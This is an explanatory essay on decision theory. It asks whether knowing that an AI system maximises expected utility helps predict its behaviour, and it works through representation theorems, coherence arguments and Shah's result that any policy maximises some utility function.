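# Does knowing that a learned system maximises expected utility let us predict its outputs?

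## Expected utility and the evaluator's question

Expected utility theory is the standard formal account of choice under uncertainty. It ranks each available act by the average value of its possible results, weighted by probability, and the chooser is supposed to take the highest-ranked act. Philosophers mostly treat it as a theory of how people ought to choose, while economists have often used it to predict how people do choose, with mixed success. Since about 2008, some writers on AI safety have applied it to machines, arguing that any sufficiently capable AI system will behave as an expected-utility maximiser. If they are right, we might hope to use the theory to predict what such systems will do.

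Suppose a company has trained an assistant to book travel for its staff. The assistant is a learned system, meaning that its behaviour comes from training on data and rewards rather than from rules someone wrote. An evaluator has to judge how it will behave before the company relies on it. She learns that it maximises expected utility, but not how likely it takes various events to be or what it favours. Tomorrow an employee will ask it to get him to a meeting in another city, and there is an expensive direct flight and a cheap one with a tight connection. The evaluator wants to predict the assistant's output, which is whatever it produces on a given input, such as an answer, a choice or an action. It might book either flight, or it might write to the client and move the meeting.

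### The formula

We describe an expected utility maximiser with two sets of numbers. Probabilities, which philosophers also call credences, represent how likely the system takes each state of the world to be. Utilities represent how strongly it favours each outcome.

For the arithmetic, take a bet on a fair coin that pays £10 on heads and costs £4 on tails. Weight each payoff by its chance and add: 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−4) = 3. The bet has an expected value of £3, although no single toss pays £3. Expected utility is the same kind of sum with two changes. Utilities replace pounds, because money is not the only thing that matters in a decision. And the agent's own probabilities replace the true chances, because the agent usually doesn't know the true chances. For an act *a*:

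EU(*a*) = Σ P(*s*) × U(*a*, *s*)

The sum runs over the possible states *s*. P(*s*) is the probability of *s*, and U(*a*, *s*) is the utility of the outcome that act *a* produces in *s*. A maximiser takes an available act with the highest expected utility.

The table applies this to the two flights. Its numbers come from an umbrella example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, with the direct flight replacing the umbrella and a late first plane replacing rain. Two assistants face the same choice, and both assign a probability of 0.6 to the first plane being late.

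| | Plane late (0.6) | Plane on time (0.4) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant 1, direct flight | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Assistant 1, cheap flight | 0 | 10 | 4 |
| Assistant 2, direct flight | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Assistant 2, cheap flight | 2 | 8 | 4.4 |

Both assistants rank a cheap, punctual trip first, an expensive, punctual trip second, and a missed meeting last. They also agree on the probability of delay. Yet Assistant 1 books the direct flight and Assistant 2 books the cheap one. So an evaluator who knew an assistant's probabilities and its ranking of the outcomes could still predict the wrong booking. She would also need to know how strongly the assistant prefers each outcome to the next.

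### The axioms and what a representation theorem proves

Why suppose that a system has such numbers at all? The usual answer starts from preferences. In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern considered an agent that chooses between lotteries, meaning options that yield various outcomes with stated probabilities. They put four conditions, or axioms, on its preferences:

- Completeness: for any two lotteries, the agent either prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
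- Transitivity: if the agent likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, then it likes A at least as much as C.
- Continuity: if the agent prefers A to B and B to C, then it prefers some gamble between A and C to a sure B, and prefers a sure B to some other gamble between A and C.
- Independence: if the agent prefers A to B, then it also prefers a chance of A to an equal chance of B when the rest of the two lotteries is identical.

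A representation theorem shows that preferences obeying certain axioms can be described as maximising expected utility. In von Neumann and Morgenstern's version, an agent's preferences satisfy the four axioms if and only if utilities can be assigned to outcomes so that the agent always ranks lotteries by expected utility.

When the probabilities in the lotteries are given, the preferences fix the utilities except for the zero point and the size of the unit, which can be chosen freely, much as they can for temperature. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* shows this with three holidays. Suppose you prefer Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam, and you are indifferent between Bangkok for sure and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. Bangkok's utility must then be 3/4 if Amsterdam's is 0 and Cardiff's is 1, or 4 if Amsterdam's is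 1 and Cardiff's is 5. On any such scale, Bangkok is three quarters of the way from Amsterdam to Cardiff.

The utilities are unique up to positive linear transformation, which means that any other set that fits has the form *u*′ = *a* × *u* + *b*, with *a* greater than zero. This multiplies every expected utility by *a* and adds *b*, so it never changes which act has the highest expected utility. The two travel assistants differ in a way that no such transformation can produce. The expensive, punctual trip sits halfway up the scale for Assistant 1 but only a third of the way up for Assistant 2, so Assistant 1 switches to the direct flight once the chance of delay passes one half, and Assistant 2 switches once it passes two thirds. At a chance of 0.6, Assistant 1 therefore chooses the direct flight and Assistant 2 does not.

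Outside gambling, few options come with known probabilities. Leonard Savage's 1954 theorem derives probabilities as well as utilities from preferences. An agent that would rather stake a prize on rain than on snow shows that it thinks rain is more likely. Given Savage's axioms, exactly one set of probabilities fits the agent's preferences. But the theorem requires a very wide range of acts, including, for every outcome, an act that produces that outcome whatever happens. Critics have asked whether any act could bring total bliss for everyone even in states where a meteor wipes out humanity. A later theorem, due to Ethan Bolker and Richard Jeffrey, does not require such acts, but it allows two pairs of probabilities and utilities to fit the same preferences and differ on which of two events is more likely.

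All of these theorems derive numbers from the agent's preferences. The evaluator hopes instead to predict the agent's behaviour from the numbers, but she knows only that suitable numbers exist, not what they are.

### Computing expected utility and merely behaving that way

"The assistant maximises expected utility" could mean that it stores probabilities and utilities, multiplies each utility by its probability, and adds the results. Or it could mean only that its choices match those of a system that does this. A system that fits this second, weaker description is an as-if maximiser.

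Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017) has a good example of the gap. Robert, a hospital administrator, wants to save as many lives as his budget allows. He funds everything that costs less than $500,000 per life saved and refuses everything that costs more than $600,000, and nothing on his list falls in between. His spending fits a price of $510,000 per life as well as it fits one of $590,000. Robert may have no price in mind, and may think it shameful to have one. *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* reports a more general version of the problem. If an agent can be described as an expected-utility maximiser whose beliefs obey the laws of probability, it can also be described as having beliefs that break those laws and not maximising expected utility. The fact that an agent can be described as maximising expected utility is therefore, by itself, poor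 evidence about what goes on inside it.

For anyone interested in machine minds this matters a good deal. For the evaluator's question it does not. Call the full rule that gives a system's output, or its chances of each output, for every input and history the system's policy. Two systems with the same policy book the same flights, whether or not one of them does sums on the way. And a system that really does compute expected utilities, and acts on the result, is also an as-if maximiser, so whatever follows from the weaker claim holds for it too. Learning that the sums take place adds nothing about the booking while the numbers in them remain unknown. (Opening the system up and reading the numbers off would be another matter, but then the reading would do the predicting.)

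### Why capable systems might be maximisers

The argument about AI goes back to *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), in which Omohundro held that self-improving systems will be driven to represent their goals as utility functions and will try to approximate rational economic behaviour. A system with one simple goal may not need a utility function. But Omohundro pointed out in the accompanying talk, Self-Aware Systems' *AGI 08 Talk The Basic AI Drives* (2009), that a chess program that also has the goal of playing checkers must somehow weigh one game against the other whenever it acts.

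The main support for the claim is an argument about sure losses. Yudkowsky imagines someone who prefers onion pizza to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion. She is about to receive a mushroom slice and pays a penny to have pineapple instead. She then accepts two free swaps, from pineapple to onion and from onion to mushroom, which leave her with the slice she started with and a penny less. Decision theorists call this a dominated strategy, since she could have kept both the slice and the penny. Yudkowsky claims more generally that an agent which never loses out in this sort of way must look, from outside, as though it had consistent probabilities and utilities.

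The argument for AI is that strong training pressure will remove such waste. Arbital's *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent* (Yudkowsky, 2015) makes the careful claim that enough optimisation should eliminate any violation a human could easily foresee. Shah's *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018) gives the reason, which is that if people could notice the failure, the system could too.

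The philosopher Adam Bales took this case apart in a 2023 paper, *Will AI avoid exploitation?*, which Riley Harris has summarised for the Global Priorities Institute. Bales finds three premises in it:

- Exploitability: an agent whose preferences break any of the axioms will accept some series of trades that ends in a sure loss.
- Avoidance: advanced AI systems will not accept such trades.
- Informativeness: knowing that a system acts as an expected-utility maximiser helps to predict its actions.

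Exploitability and avoidance, together with a representation theorem, are meant to show that advanced systems behave as if they maximise expected utility. Informativeness would make that conclusion worth having.

Bales rejects exploitability because an agent can violate continuity without ever accepting a guaranteed loss. For example, an agent might be so averse to some outcome that it will pay a penny to escape a one-in-ten risk of it, and the same penny to escape a one-in-a-billion risk. Its preferences are strange, but they don't lead it into a guaranteed loss. Against avoidance, Bales argues that full immunity to exploitation takes more effort than it is worth. Deciding consistently across every possible situation takes an impossible amount of computation, and it helps only if somebody is in a position to offer the ruinous trades. A rival could instead take advantage of the system by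 knowing more about the stock market. Company boards often decide by majority vote, which can produce circular preferences even when each member's own preferences are consistent, yet companies survive in highly competitive markets.

Elliott Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, questions completeness instead. Thornley argues that having to pick one of two options doesn't make an agent's preferences complete, because the agent may prefer neither. It may be indifferent, or it may have what Thornley calls a preferential gap, which completeness forbids. A small bonus distinguishes the two cases. Someone indifferent between two pots of ten dollars will take whichever pot gains a dollar. Someone with a preferential gap between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may still prefer neither when a dollar is added to the egg.

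A trader might be able to profit from the gap. Suppose the agent holds the egg and the dollar. It might swap them for the album, then swap the album for the egg alone, losing a dollar without ever acting against its preferences. Thornley's agent avoids this loss by never choosing anything it likes less than an option it has already turned down, so it keeps the album. If its strict preferences are transitive and it can foresee the trades on offer, it can follow this policy without ever acting against a preference. One may object that once the dollar is gone, its earlier availability shouldn't affect the agent's choice. This objection has some force as a claim about ideal rationality, and Johan Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) examines at book length what such trades show about rationality. But Thornley is disputing a prediction about machines, and it is hard to see why training would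 remove a habit that does the system no harm.

These objections seem strong enough to defeat the claim that advanced systems *must* be maximisers. They don't rule out the weaker claim, made in AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), that there is some pressure, of unspecified strength, towards coherence. The evaluator can set this dispute aside and suppose she is certain that the travel assistant satisfies all four axioms without exception. That leaves the premise of informativeness, which Bales also rejects, arguing that any behaviour fits some choice of probabilities and utilities.

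### Five things to predict

"Predict its actions" could mean any of five things to an evaluator, and the same knowledge can be valuable for one and useless for another.

1. The exact output: which flight the assistant books tomorrow, and the wording of the message in which it reports the booking.
2. The chances of each output: for instance, 70% for the direct flight, 25% for the cheap one and 5% for anything else.
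3. Exclusions: outputs that the assistant will not produce, such as a payment to a stranger's account.
4. The frequency of a kind of output across many uses: how many of next year's 100,000 bookings will go over budget, with no attempt to say which ones.
5. The end result of a course of action: that the employee reaches the meeting on time, by whatever route.

If we knew the system's exact output for every input and could forecast what people will ask, we could work out the chances, exclusions and frequencies. The end results would also depend on how airlines and clients respond. Inferences in the other direction are weaker. If the system overspends on one booking in a thousand, there could be a small risk for every traveller, or it could overspend every time for a few travellers whose requests share some odd feature.

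End results can be easier to predict than the steps that lead to them. If the evaluator knew that the assistant wanted the employee to arrive on time and was good at arranging it, she could be confident that he would, without knowing which airline he would take. But she couldn't make that prediction just from knowing that the assistant maximises expected utility, because that doesn't establish what it wants or how competent it is.

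A strict maximiser with a single best act always takes it, and when several acts tie for best, the theory doesn't specify how it picks. So if an evaluator gives an act a 70% chance, that figure must reflect the evaluator's own ignorance, the way the assistant breaks ties, or noise in its choices. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes Boltzmann rationality, the model of noisy choice that machine-learning researchers most often use for people. In this model, the probability of a choice is proportional to exp(β × EU), where β measures how reliably the chooser picks the better option. At β = 0 the choice is random, and as β grows it approaches strict maximisation. If Assistant 1 fits this model, with an expected utility of 5 for the direct flight and 4 for the other, it books the direct flight about 73% of the time at β = 1 and more than 99% of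 the time at β = 5. To predict how often it books each flight, even an evaluator who knew every probability and utility would also need to know β.

At most, the argument from sure losses might rule out some outputs. Yudkowsky claimed on Arbital that humans should not expect to foresee a violation of coherence in a highly optimised system. We would then not expect the travel assistant to pay to swap the direct flight for the cheap one and then pay again to swap back. Whether the argument rules out even this depends on what counts as the same flight the second time.

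## Why any behaviour can be described as maximising expected utility

Suppose the travel assistant holds a seat on the direct flight. At nine o'clock it pays £20 to change to the cheap flight, and at ten it pays another £20 to change back. It now has its original seat and £40 less. But it may have wanted a cheap booking from nine to ten and a direct one from ten onwards, in which case it got what it paid for each time and didn't waste money in the way a coherent system avoids. That preference would be odd, but it is consistent with the four axioms.

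If odd wants are always available to explain odd behaviour, then the evaluator has learned very little. We can set the argument out in five steps:

1. A system is an as-if maximiser if some probabilities and utilities make each of its choices a best choice.
2. Expected utility theory does not limit what a system may care about. Any difference between two courses of events, including the time and the system's own past actions, may count as a difference between outcomes and may carry any utility.
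3. Given that freedom, every policy maximises some utility function.
4. So every system, whatever its policy, is an as-if maximiser.
5. A description that fits every policy does not narrow down which policy a system has. So learning that a system is an as-if maximiser does not help to predict its outputs.

The argument starts with a definition, followed by a short proof that every policy maximises the expected value of some utility function. Most of the dispute is about whether anything can count as a difference between outcomes, and whether the conclusion about prediction follows.

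### Shah's construction

The proof comes from Shah's 2018 post. Let *h* be a history, meaning everything the system has observed and done so far, and let *a* be an action open to it. For a policy π, define:

U(*h*, *a*) = 1 if π takes *a* after *h*, and 0 otherwise.

The sum of these utilities over a run of *T* steps is at most *T*, because each step contributes at most 1. The policy π reaches this maximum by contributing 1 at every step, while any course of action that departs from π even once totals at most *T* − 1.

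Probabilities play no part in this. The policy collects *T* however the world responds, so its expected utility is *T* whatever the system believes.

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) had already used a similar construction to show that some reward function would produce the behaviour a designer intends. Every few steps, the system receives a reward if and only if its history so far belongs to the set of all histories in which it behaves as intended. A system that maximises this reward will therefore behave as intended.

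This version also works for systems that can stop early, which Shah's does not. Suppose a job can last ten steps and the policy switches the system off at the third. Shah's function gives this a total of 3. A system that stayed on would get 0 for the third step, but if the policy for a system still running is to work to the end, it could get 1 for each of the seven remaining steps and total 9. The policy would then fail to maximise the function built from it. This version avoids the problem by giving points only while the whole history matches the policy, so the system that stayed on would total 2.

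Leike and colleagues were clear that it is easier to show that such a function exists than to learn it. A designer must still find a reward model that can represent the function, learn it from a reasonable amount of data, and generalise correctly. The evaluator has a similar difficulty. She could write down Shah's function for the travel assistant only if she already knew what the assistant does after every history, and then she would have nothing left to predict.

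### A system that twitches at random

*Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024) shows, in a related formal result, that any deterministic behaviour can be represented as the uniquely optimal solution to a control problem. Shah's best-known example, a robot that just twitches, is not deterministic. We can picture it as a random number generator wired to a motor that jerks an arm left or right with equal chance once a second, with nothing in the machine corresponding to a goal.

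If we record a twitching robot's movements for ten seconds, we can define a utility function that gives 1 to each twitch that occurred, given the twitches before it, and 0 to any alternative. The robot's behaviour maximises this function. If it had broken down after six seconds, we could have given utility 1 to breaking down at that moment, and its behaviour would still have maximised utility.

Each of the 1,024 possible sequences of ten twitches maximises some utility function. So an evaluator who learns in advance that the robot is an as-if maximiser cannot rule out any of them. Watching the first nine twitches doesn't help her predict the tenth either, because some utility functions that fit those nine favour left next and others favour right.

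The construction here fits the sequence that the robot produced, not the half-and-half rule that produced it. No assignment of utilities to the twitches makes that rule better than every alternative, because the expected utility of tossing a coin between two acts is the average of their utilities, which can't exceed the larger of the two. The rule can only tie for best, when both twitches have the same utility. A maximiser may pick any of several tied acts, so the robot still counts as maximising expected utility.

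### The fruit trader

Bales illustrates this with behaviour that seems to violate an axiom. A trader starts with an apple and pays a penny to swap it for a banana, another penny to swap the banana for a carrot, and a third to swap the carrot for an apple. If the only outcomes are having an apple, a banana or a carrot, her preferences are circular and violate transitivity.

Bales's remedy is to include the time in each outcome. A banana at time 1 is then a different outcome from a banana at time 2, and the trader may value them differently. For example, suppose a banana at time 1, a carrot at time 2 and an apple at time 3 each have a utility of 1, every other holding has a utility of 0, and each penny the trader pays reduces utility by 0.01.

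| Swaps accepted | Held at times 1, 2 and 3 | Utility of holdings | Total after pennies |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | apple, apple, apple | 0 + 0 + 1 | 1 |
| One | banana, banana, banana | 1 + 0 + 0 | 0.99 |
| Two | banana, carrot, carrot | 1 + 1 + 0 | 1.98 |
| Three | banana, carrot, apple | 1 + 1 + 1 | 2.97 |

Going all the way round is her best available plan. We accept this kind of explanation in ordinary life. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, imagines an airline boasting that it has exploited someone who paid to fly to Paris and then paid again to fly home. The traveller isn't worried, because she wanted to be in Paris for a while and then at home.

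Bales adds that, for any course of action, we can assign positive utility to carrying out each of its actions and 0 to everything else. He concludes that the premise of informativeness is as false as it could be.

### Fixed utilities and free probabilities

Suppose we try to avoid this problem by fixing the utilities, so that we know a woman cares only about money and values every pound equally. She refuses the earlier coin bet, which pays £10 on heads and costs £4 on tails. If the coin is fair, the bet is worth £3 to her, so she seems to have made a mistake.

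Her refusal is consistent with maximising expected utility if she thinks the coin favours tails strongly enough. Let *p* be her probability of heads. The expected value of the bet is 10*p* − 4(1 − *p*) = 14*p* − 4, which is negative whenever *p* is below 2/7, or about 29%.

If she also refuses the reverse bet on the same toss, in which she wins £10 on tails and loses £4 on heads, her probability of tails would also have to be 2/7 or less, and the two probabilities could not add up to 1. So her beliefs about the coin cannot explain both refusals. But both make sense if she thinks that the bookmaker never pays winners, or that her employer will fine her £20 for gambling.

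This generalises to a counterpart of Shah's construction in which utility is fixed as money. For any finite record of behaviour, we can suppose the system was certain that it would receive a million pounds after the record ended if and only if it had acted exactly as the record shows. If all other sums at stake were far smaller, every action in the record maximised expected money. The system may also have updated its beliefs correctly on everything it saw, because nothing it could see during the record would count against a belief about what happens afterwards.

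In a 2019 reply to the debate, the AI researcher Richard Ngo pointed out that for any bounded set of observed actions, there is some pathological set of starting beliefs that justifies it. We could insist on reasonable starting beliefs, but as Ngo says, nobody agrees on what makes them reasonable.

### The Allais choices

All this may seem to prove too much. If every policy maximises something, what did von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem exclude? It does exclude some patterns of preference, and the best-known example comes from the French economist Maurice Allais, who put forward two pairs of gambles in 1953. In millions of pounds, they are:

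| | Gamble | Prizes |
|---|---|---|
| First choice | A | 1 for certain |
| | B | 10% chance of 5, 89% chance of 1, 1% chance of nothing |
| Second choice | C | 11% chance of 1, 89% chance of nothing |
| | D | 10% chance of 5, 90% chance of nothing |

Many people prefer A to B and D to C. Write *u*(5), *u*(1) and *u*(0) for the utilities of the prizes. Preferring A to B requires

*u*(1) > 0.10*u*(5) + 0.89*u*(1) + 0.01*u*(0), which simplifies to 0.11*u*(1) > 0.10*u*(5) + 0.01*u*(0).

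Preferring D to C requires

0.10*u*(5) + 0.90*u*(0) > 0.11*u*(1) + 0.89*u*(0), which simplifies to 0.10*u*(5) + 0.01*u*(0) > 0.11*u*(1).

These contradict each other whatever the three utilities are. So here the theory does rule out something that people really do. Grace says that humans are "insistently incoherent" on these choices.

But the contradiction depends on using the same *u*(0) throughout. Someone who turns down a sure million and ends up with nothing might feel much worse than someone who gets nothing from a gamble that was always likely to fail. Suppose *u*(1) is 1, *u*(5) is 1.2, and getting nothing is worth −2 after turning down a sure million and 0 otherwise. Then A is worth 1 and B is worth 0.99, while C is worth 0.11 and D is worth 0.12. The person prefers A and D and maximises expected utility. The theorem constrains this person's choices only if we count "nothing" as a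 single outcome, and it gives us no reason to do so.

### What Shah concedes

In a later discussion of Shah's post, one reviewer objected that the construction works less well when we can specify everything a system would do, including in situations that never arise, as we often can with software. Shah agreed that the claim of expected-utility maximisation is not vacuous in this case, but maintained that the abstract argument for danger from AI still fails.

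The concession is puzzling at first, because the construction already covers what a policy does after every history, including those that never occur. I think the Allais paradox best explains it.

The evaluator can restart a copy of the travel assistant from the same state for each of the two choices, so that neither choice is part of the other's history. Differences in time or memory then can't explain an inconsistent pair of answers. The options offered could still explain it, because getting nothing when a sure million was on offer is different from getting nothing when it wasn't. The evaluator has to assume that the assistant doesn't care about this difference, which is a modest assumption for most purposes but doesn't follow from the axioms.

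Shah made this point in the same exchange. When we study a particular system, we can often easily tell which resources are scarce for it, and once we assume that much, the theorems do have content. The reviewer's example was a bacterium swimming in search of food. If we assume that food and energy are the resources that matter, consistency has implications for how the bacterium should use them, and observation could show those implications to be wrong. Shah was objecting to an argument that assumes only that a system is intelligent.

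### States and histories

Ngo considers two ways to define outcomes in advance, either as states, meaning snapshots of the world at one moment, or as whole histories. A traveller might pay $50 to go from San Francisco to San Jose, $50 to go on to Berkeley, and $50 to return to San Francisco. Her preferences are circular if outcomes are states, because she has paid $150 to end up where she started, but they need not be if outcomes are histories, because she may like making round trips.

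Defining utility over states seems better for making predictions, but it excludes some sensible goals. Ngo's example is a writer who wants somebody to read her book every year for a thousand years. The state of the world at any one moment can't show whether she has succeeded, because the records may be lost or false. Shah's example is a musician who wants to play a whole song, and who would not be satisfied with playing the last note while falsely remembering the rest.

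Defining preferences over states doesn't let us predict behaviour either. The traveller returns to San Francisco older and with memories of the trip, so she is never in exactly the same state twice. And a system that is indifferent between all states can do anything without being inconsistent. Ngo ultimately abandons formal coherence as a predictor of real behaviour in favour of the admittedly vague notion of a goal-directed system.

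Wei Dai proposed fixing this by treating two histories as the same outcome unless the difference is likely to matter to some process that shapes systems in our world, such as a company training a model. The exact order of a robot's random twitches doesn't matter to any such process, so the order that occurred counts as the same outcome as many others, and no utility function can single it out. Defenders of the argument from sure losses similarly reply that systems are trained on results, so training would remove any tendency to pay to end up back where they started.

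Both replies are plausible, and either might help the evaluator by adding information about what training rewards. But if trainers rewarded a system for an exact sequence of movements, it would be just as much a maximiser, and the evaluator would have to predict quite different behaviour.

### Which differences may count

Philosophers debated this well before anyone applied it to AI. John Broome's *Can a Humean be moderate?* (1993) discusses a view derived from David Hume, that no preference is irrational in itself, not even preferring the destruction of the world to the scratching of your finger. Moderate Humeans add that some combinations of preferences are irrational, such as circular ones, while extreme Humeans do not. Broome argues that the moderate position is unstable.

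His example is Maurice, who prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, visiting Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to staying at home. Maurice denies that these preferences form a cycle. He explains that staying at home would be cowardly if he could have gone mountaineering, but not if he could have gone to Rome. He therefore counts the two ways of staying at home as different outcomes, which gives him four outcomes that he can rank without a cycle.

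Filipović, in *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*, examines this strategy of saving the axioms by describing the objects of preference in more detail. Sometimes the strategy is clearly right. Amartya Sen described a guest who takes a large apple over an orange and an orange over a small apple, but who politely takes the small apple when the alternative is the large one. These choices form a cycle, but nobody would call the guest confused. Broome worries that if every redescription is acceptable, no one's choices can ever violate transitivity.

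Broome sees two ways to prevent this. We could treat two outcomes as different only when the difference makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Or we could let Maurice distinguish as many outcomes as he likes, but require him to be indifferent between them unless he has a rational ground for preferring one. Either rule implies that some preferences are irrational whatever else the person prefers, and a Humean can't accept that.

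Some philosophers have proposed gentler solutions. James Dreier suggested asking Maurice whether he cares which alternative he turned down. If he doesn't, or if he had never noticed the circle, then his preferences are irrational after all. In *Decision Theory and Folk Psychology* (1991), Philip Pettit took the problem to show that decision theory is incomplete. He argued that people want outcomes because of the properties those outcomes have. Decision theory, on his account, starts from attitudes to outcomes and doesn't determine when two outcomes are the same, so the criterion for sameness has to come from our everyday understanding of what moves people.

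How much these answers help depends on what the theory is for. Buchak's (2009) review of José Luis Bermúdez's *Decision Theory and Rationality* distinguishes using decision theory to guide one's own actions, to assess other people's decisions, and to predict and explain them. Broome's rules suit assessment, since we may criticise Maurice if he distinguishes two ways of staying at home without good reason. But a predictor needs to know which differences affect the system's choices, whether or not they should. If the travel assistant books different flights depending on whether the request ends with a full stop, the predictor has to take the full stop into account.

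Pettit's answer is useful for predicting behaviour, at least in people. We know a great deal about what people care about, so we rarely suspect a shopper of having a special fondness for bananas at noon. An evaluator has less knowledge of this kind to draw on when predicting what a learned system will do.

### Limits on the utility function

In a review that appears with Shah's post, the AI alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy accepts the core of his argument but thinks it misses Yudkowsky's claim. She reads Yudkowsky as starting with an agent that is already goal-directed and concluding that expected-utility maximisation is the right mathematical model for it. She concedes that even this conclusion "doesn't buy us much" without further constraints.

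She favours considering only utilities that depend on the state of the environment, and not on an arbitrary function of the system's own behaviour. This excludes Shah's function, which rewards the system for its actions themselves. One drawback is that the constraint would also exclude the author and the musician if applied strictly to single moments. It also leaves the evaluator with a vast range of possible goals. If the travel assistant cares only about the state of the world, it might still want its users to reach their meetings, or want the airline to prosper.

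A different constraint is simplicity. A complete list of what a robot with two possible movements does after each sequence of 300 movements would need 2^300 entries, or about 2 × 10^90, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. No physical system can contain an arbitrary list of that size, so nobody could build most of the policies covered by Shah's proof. This does restrict behaviour, but it applies to every physical system, so the evaluator could already use it before she heard about expected utility.

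Ronny Fernandez uses simplicity differently, to judge when it is a good idea to model something as a maximiser. Fernandez agrees with Shah that we can model anything this way. It is usually a good idea with a chess program, because working out what would win the game is much easier than tracing the code by hand. It is a bad idea with the twitching robot, because a short computer program can print "twitch" over and over. A program that modelled the whole world and then picked the behaviour whose consequences matched those of the robot's actual twitches would be much longer and would predict no better. For Fernandez, a system seems goal-directed to us when our best way of predicting it is to treat it as a maximiser with particular utilities and beliefs.

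On this account, learning that a system is *well* modelled as a maximiser is informative, since most things are not. Shah replied that what counts as a good model depends on who is predicting. People with no technical knowledge may predict a laptop best by assuming that it wants something, but that is no reason to fear laptops. We can predict a chess program's moves because we know that it is trying to win. If the evaluator learns only that a good model of this kind exists for the travel assistant, she knows that the model is worth looking for, but she still has to find the utilities and beliefs that go into it.

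### Grace's reply

Grace rejects the final inference, from "any behaviour is consistent with maximising" to "maximising has no implications for behaviour". She argues that prediction is a matter of probability, not logical consistency. A theory can leave every behaviour possible and still make some much more likely than others.

This is correct as a general point, but it does not rescue the as-if claim. If every possible policy counts as maximising, the evaluator was already certain that the assistant was an as-if maximiser, so being told this can't change any of her probabilities. Grace anticipates this problem and responds by redefining coherence as a relation between a system's behaviour and its internal preferences and beliefs. On her definition, behaviour that an outsider could explain as maximising may still be incoherent.

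Her example is an assistant that buys its user a gym membership. It offers to pay $5 a week, agrees to $7 for a version with morning classes, and then accepts $1 off for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 for a membership that seems no better than the one at $5. An outsider could say the assistant enjoys agreeing to things. But suppose its internal preferences are for the user to have a membership, to have a better one, and to keep her money, and it weighs these differently from one comparison to the next. Then it is wasting something it values, and it has a reason to change if it can notice this and is able to.

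Grace also describes two couples sitting in parked cars. One couple is happily passing the time, while the other is deadlocked because one partner wants to climb a mountain and the other wants to swim in the sea. Both cars stay parked for now, but we would expect the second couple to drive off once they settle the argument. So knowing about internal conflict can help us predict behaviour when the behaviour so far does not.

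This seems right, and it means that knowing a system is under pressure to become more coherent helps somewhat in predicting it. Grace expects such a system to resemble its earlier self, with fewer conflicts between its preferences. If it used to value a red ball at anywhere between ten and fifteen blue ones, it is more likely to settle on twelve than to start valuing something unrelated, such as riding dolphins. She also guesses that these changes will tend to make systems more goal-directed.

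However, the pressure may never have much effect. An AI Impacts page, written mainly by Grace, lists four conditions for a system to reform itself. It must be able to detect the inconsistency, the likely losses must be large enough to make the problem a priority, the prospect of loss must move it towards coherence, and it must be able to alter its own preferences. Even the third condition can fail, if a system that has lost money through a series of trades, each of which it liked, concludes that losing money is good.

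The evaluator also can't use the argument to learn the system's internal preferences, which she most needs to know. In Grace's example, someone who has studied the gym assistant's preferences could predict that a more coherent successor will stop paying $6 for the evening membership. Knowing only that the successor is coherent isn't enough to predict this, because a coherent assistant might value agreeing to things.

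### The exact result

For any finite record of what a system observed and did, we can choose a way of describing outcomes, along with utilities and probabilities, so that every action in the record maximised expected utility. Whatever action the system might take next, we can choose them to fit the record and make that action best too. So knowing only that a system maximises expected utility doesn't rule out any record of behaviour or any continuation of one.

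The claim that a system maximises expected utility rules out behaviour only if we limit the outcomes, utilities and probabilities together. If we leave the outcomes open, we can count the fruit trader's same piece of fruit at different times as different outcomes. If we fix everything but the utilities, the system may be indifferent to everything, so any choice fits the claim. If we fix everything but the probabilities, the system may have expected a million pounds for behaving exactly as it did. But suppose a system cares only about how much money it ends up with, always prefers more to less, and accepts the stated chances. If it maximises expected utility, it will not pay extra to have A instead of B and also pay extra to have D instead of C.

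## What consistency predicts once the outcomes are fixed

Suppose the evaluator decides in advance that a trip has three possible outcomes: the employee arrives on time and cheaply (A), arrives on time at high cost (B), or misses the meeting (C). She assumes that the assistant's preferences depend only on these outcomes, and not on the time of day, the other flights on offer or what it booked last week. She also assumes that it uses the stated probabilities. If the cheap flight has a tight connection that works 80% of the time, the assistant treats that flight as an 80% chance of A and a 20% chance of C.

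These assumptions rule out the redescriptions that let any behaviour count as maximising. The evaluator still doesn't know the assistant's utilities, but she can now learn about them from its bookings.

### Two bookings

The evaluator has seen the assistant make two bookings. The assistant booked the direct flight when the connection had a 50% chance of working, and the cheap one when the connection had an 80% chance.

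We can choose the zero point and the unit of the utility scale, so let *u*(A) = 1 and *u*(C) = 0, and write *b* for *u*(B). The assistant chose B over a 50% chance of A, with C otherwise, which has an expected utility of 0.5, so *b* is at least 0.5. It chose an 80% chance of A, with C otherwise, over B. That gamble has an expected utility of 0.8, so *b* is at most 0.8.

This scale presupposes that the assistant prefers A to C, which the bookings almost establish by themselves. Together they imply that

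0.8*u*(A) + 0.2*u*(C) ≥ *u*(B) ≥ 0.5*u*(A) + 0.5*u*(C),

and so *u*(A) ≥ *u*(C). If the two were equal, *u*(B) would have to equal them as well, and the assistant would be indifferent to how any trip turned out. Leaving that case aside, the evaluator can predict several bookings that she has never seen:

| New choice | Expected utilities | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Direct flight, or a connection with a 90% chance | *b* and 0.9 | Cheap flight |
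| Direct flight, or a connection with a 40% chance | *b* and 0.4 | Direct flight |
| Direct flight, or a connection with a 65% chance | *b* and 0.65 | Open |
| Direct flight that a strike may cancel (50%), or a connection with a 20% chance | 0.5*b* and 0.2 | Direct flight |

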